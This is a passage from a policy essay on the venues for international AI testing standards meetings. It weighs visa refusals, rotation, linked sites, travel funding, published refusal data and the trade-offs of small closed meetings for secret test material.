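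Rotating meeting locations shares the burden of travel, but there is little sign that it brings in people who keep attending. Few of the Australians who came to the IETF's Brisbane meeting went on to the Montreal meeting, and African attendance at ISO's environmental committee stayed low after its Johannesburg meeting. Earlier notice would be a cheaper improvement. 3GPP requires hosts to send invitations only four weeks before a meeting, but asks them to do so at least three months ahead, and preferably six, to help delegates who need visas.

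### A fixed seat with a promise of entry

A forum that always met in one city could ask the government there to guarantee entry. The best-known guarantee is the 1947 headquarters agreement between the United Nations and the United States, which requires American authorities to let representatives of member states reach the UN's headquarters in New York.

The United States has nevertheless kept delegates out. In May 2026 a Russian deputy foreign minister did not receive a visa for a Security Council meeting. Russia's ambassador said the agreement requires access for all officials, "barring none", and the State Department said it takes its obligations seriously, according to News Times' *Russia says US did not grant visa for official* (2026). Iran's foreign minister stayed away from the same meeting because of "visa issues", according to PassBlue's *US Blocks VIPs From Iran and Russia From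 Participating in Security Council* (2026).

In September the United States refused visas to a Palestinian delegation to the General Assembly for the second year in a row, citing, among other reasons, the Palestinian Authority's legal action against Israel in international courts. The Assembly rebuked the United States in a nearly unanimous vote (Raw Story, *UN rebukes 'indefensible' Trump admin move on world stage with near-unanimous vote*, 2026). Days later, Iranian state media reported that the United States had also refused visas to members of the Iranian president's delegation (Jamaica Observer, *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members*, 2026).

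The UN set up a committee for these disputes in 1971. Cuba complained to the committee about slow American visas in 2001, according to the United Nations' *Host Committee Discusses 'Discriminatory' Travel Restrictions Imposed on Certain Missions*, and Iran sent the committee a similar letter in October 2025. An agreement gives a country grounds to complain, but the host still decides who gets a visa.

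Resident staff kept the Palestinians represented in 2026. The New Indian Express' *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (2026) reports that diplomats already accredited in New York would attend in place of the delegation. The strongest argument for a fixed seat is that governments can keep people there. But a resident diplomat is a poor substitute for an engineer who can argue about how to score a test, and small countries cannot post such an engineer abroad.

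Geneva has a better record as a fallback. The General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine there in December 1988, after the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa. Switzerland also has an agreement with the UN, but delegates still need Schengen visas. Nobody seems to publish how often consulates refuse people the UN has invited.

The UN's dialogue on AI is due in New York in 2027. The American restrictions exempt diplomats, so Nigeria can send officials, but a Nigerian researcher speaking at a side event would usually need the visa that the United States has suspended. SC 42 and the IETF are not UN bodies and have no host-country treaty anywhere. They could try meeting at a UN agency in Geneva, but they would have to stop rotating locations, and the same people would have to fly far every time.

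### Linked sites and written decisions

Linked sites help most when the main host is hard to enter. If the 20 delegates could choose between San Francisco and Singapore, expected absences would fall from 5.6 to 1.9. Linking Geneva with Singapore would not reduce absences below the 1.9 expected for Singapore alone, and the $2,400 saved in fares would hardly pay for a second venue.

Time zones limit which sites can meet together. In winter, 16:00 to 20:00 in San Francisco is 08:00 to 12:00 the next day in Singapore, so the two cities could share a half-day session. A Geneva morning overlaps with a Singapore afternoon for about three hours, when it is night in California. The bigger drawback is that staff of the Californian AI companies would gather in San Francisco and most African and Asian delegates in Singapore, so corridor conversations would rarely include both groups. The IETF's room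 in Tokyo worked well enough for its 30 or so participants, but most of them already knew the organisation.

Drafting online and confirming decisions in writing would widen access further, since nobody needs a visa to take part. SC 42 already works partly this way. Half its plenary delegates attend remotely, and every national body can vote on the enquiry draft. But people in the room have an advantage at the meeting that decides what to do with the comments on that draft. The committee could hold those sessions online and keep contested sentences open for a fixed period afterwards, as the IETF does when it takes a decision back to the mailing list. At hybrid meetings, it should let remote delegates object, which 3GPP does not allow.

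3GPP's experience during the pandemic suggests that online drafting works among people who already know each other, but many members of the AI committees are new. For these committees, drafting remotely and meeting occasionally in person is therefore safer than working entirely online.

Outsiders cannot vote in the institutes' network, but it could publish drafts and answer every comment in writing, as ISO committees must. This would cost less than moving its meetings.

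### Paying for travel

A travel fund can bring more delegates to some host cities than others. Suppose the committee pays for its delegates from Bangladesh, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Senegal and South Africa. Fares, hotels and meals in Singapore would cost about $14,600 for a week, or $29,200 a year for two plenaries. At the rates above, four or five of the six would arrive. In San Francisco, the committee would have to budget $16,200 for a week and could expect two to arrive.

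The money would achieve more if it supported the same people over many meetings, because that is how participants gain standing at the IETF and 3GPP. Bringing one evaluator to six meetings probably does more than bringing six evaluators to one. Reserving seats without paying for travel did little for the African members of ISO's social responsibility group. Sponsorship by a rich member, such as France's for Morocco, is quicker to arrange but lets the sponsor choose whom to help.

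Travel funding does not free up staff, so a national body with three engineers for all its committees might reasonably decline a free ticket to an AI plenary.

### Publishing refusals and arrivals

Governments publish more data on visa refusals than standards bodies do. The American table covers nearly every nationality, and the European Commission's *Short-stay visas issued by Schengen countries* (2024) lists the numbers of applications and visas issued at each consulate since 2009. SC 42 does not report refusals or attendance by country.

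After each meeting, an organiser could publish how many people registered to attend in person, how many applied for a visa, how many were approved, refused or still waiting when the meeting opened, and how many arrived. It would have to ask people directly, because registration lists are unreliable. 3GPP warns its hosts that some delegates forget to register and others register but don't attend. Figures for small delegations would need to be grouped by region to make individuals harder to identify, since a refusal on record can count against a person's next application.

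These figures would still leave out deterred participants, but they would supply the delegate refusal rates missing from the worked example and let a committee check whether a host had kept its promises. This is the cheapest option, and it would make both rotation and travel funds work better.

### The case for small closed meetings

Some AI testing work may be better done by a few specialists meeting near the leading laboratories and institutes. The models and the people who know how to bring out their full ability are mostly there. Anthropic needed such models to reply quickly to OpenAI on perplexity.

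Speed is another reason, because ISO's three rounds of comments and ballots take at least 26 weeks even if nobody objects, and a test of an AI system can go out of date in that time. Small groups also settle difficult points within large bodies, as 3GPP delegates do during coffee breaks.

Of the arguments against large meetings, the need for secrecy is the hardest to answer. If test questions leak, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, making the scores much less meaningful. Tests of whether a model can help somebody make a weapon may also contain dangerous information. An organiser cannot safely share such material with 250 delegates, half of them on home connections.

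The evidence that small groups work faster is weaker than it sounds. The institutes' network, with ten members and no ballots, took 20 months from its first meeting to complete its first guidance, though it had other work in that time and its members may have needed to learn to work together.

Supporters of wide participation reply that countries will not adopt rules they had no part in writing. Internet standards are a counterexample, since they are used everywhere even though about four in five respondents to the IETF's surveys live in North America or Europe. But networks must adopt those standards to connect to one another. Governments face no such pressure to adopt a shared AI test. They can score models their own way, and their companies lose little except the ability to compare results.

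Large countries can write their own rules if the shared ones do not suit them. India developed its own variant of 5G before 3GPP absorbed it, and China's AI standards committee draws more people to a domestic meeting than SC 42 draws to a plenary. Small countries usually cannot write their own rules and may adopt whatever exists, so the stronger argument for including them is that the tests will be worse without them. For example, the drafting group may not notice that a safeguard fails in Hausa. The network's members have accepted that languages and cultures matter to testing, but no published study compares how widely governments adopt protocols from closed and open groups.

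Secrecy and openness conflict less over some parts of a protocol than others. Test questions, answers and dangerous outputs need small meetings of vetted people. The definition of what a test measures, the rule on whether each model gets its best prompt, and the report format don't need secrecy. The network's first guidance consists of this kind of text. Ten institutes could keep the questions private and still draft the rest openly.

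Closed groups also have to choose where to meet. Kenya belongs to the institutes' network, and its officials can usually travel on official visas. But if they wanted to bring a Kenyan academic to a meeting in San Diego, the academic would have to apply for an ordinary visitor visa. American consulates refused 68% of Kenyan applicants for that visa in the 2025 fiscal year.
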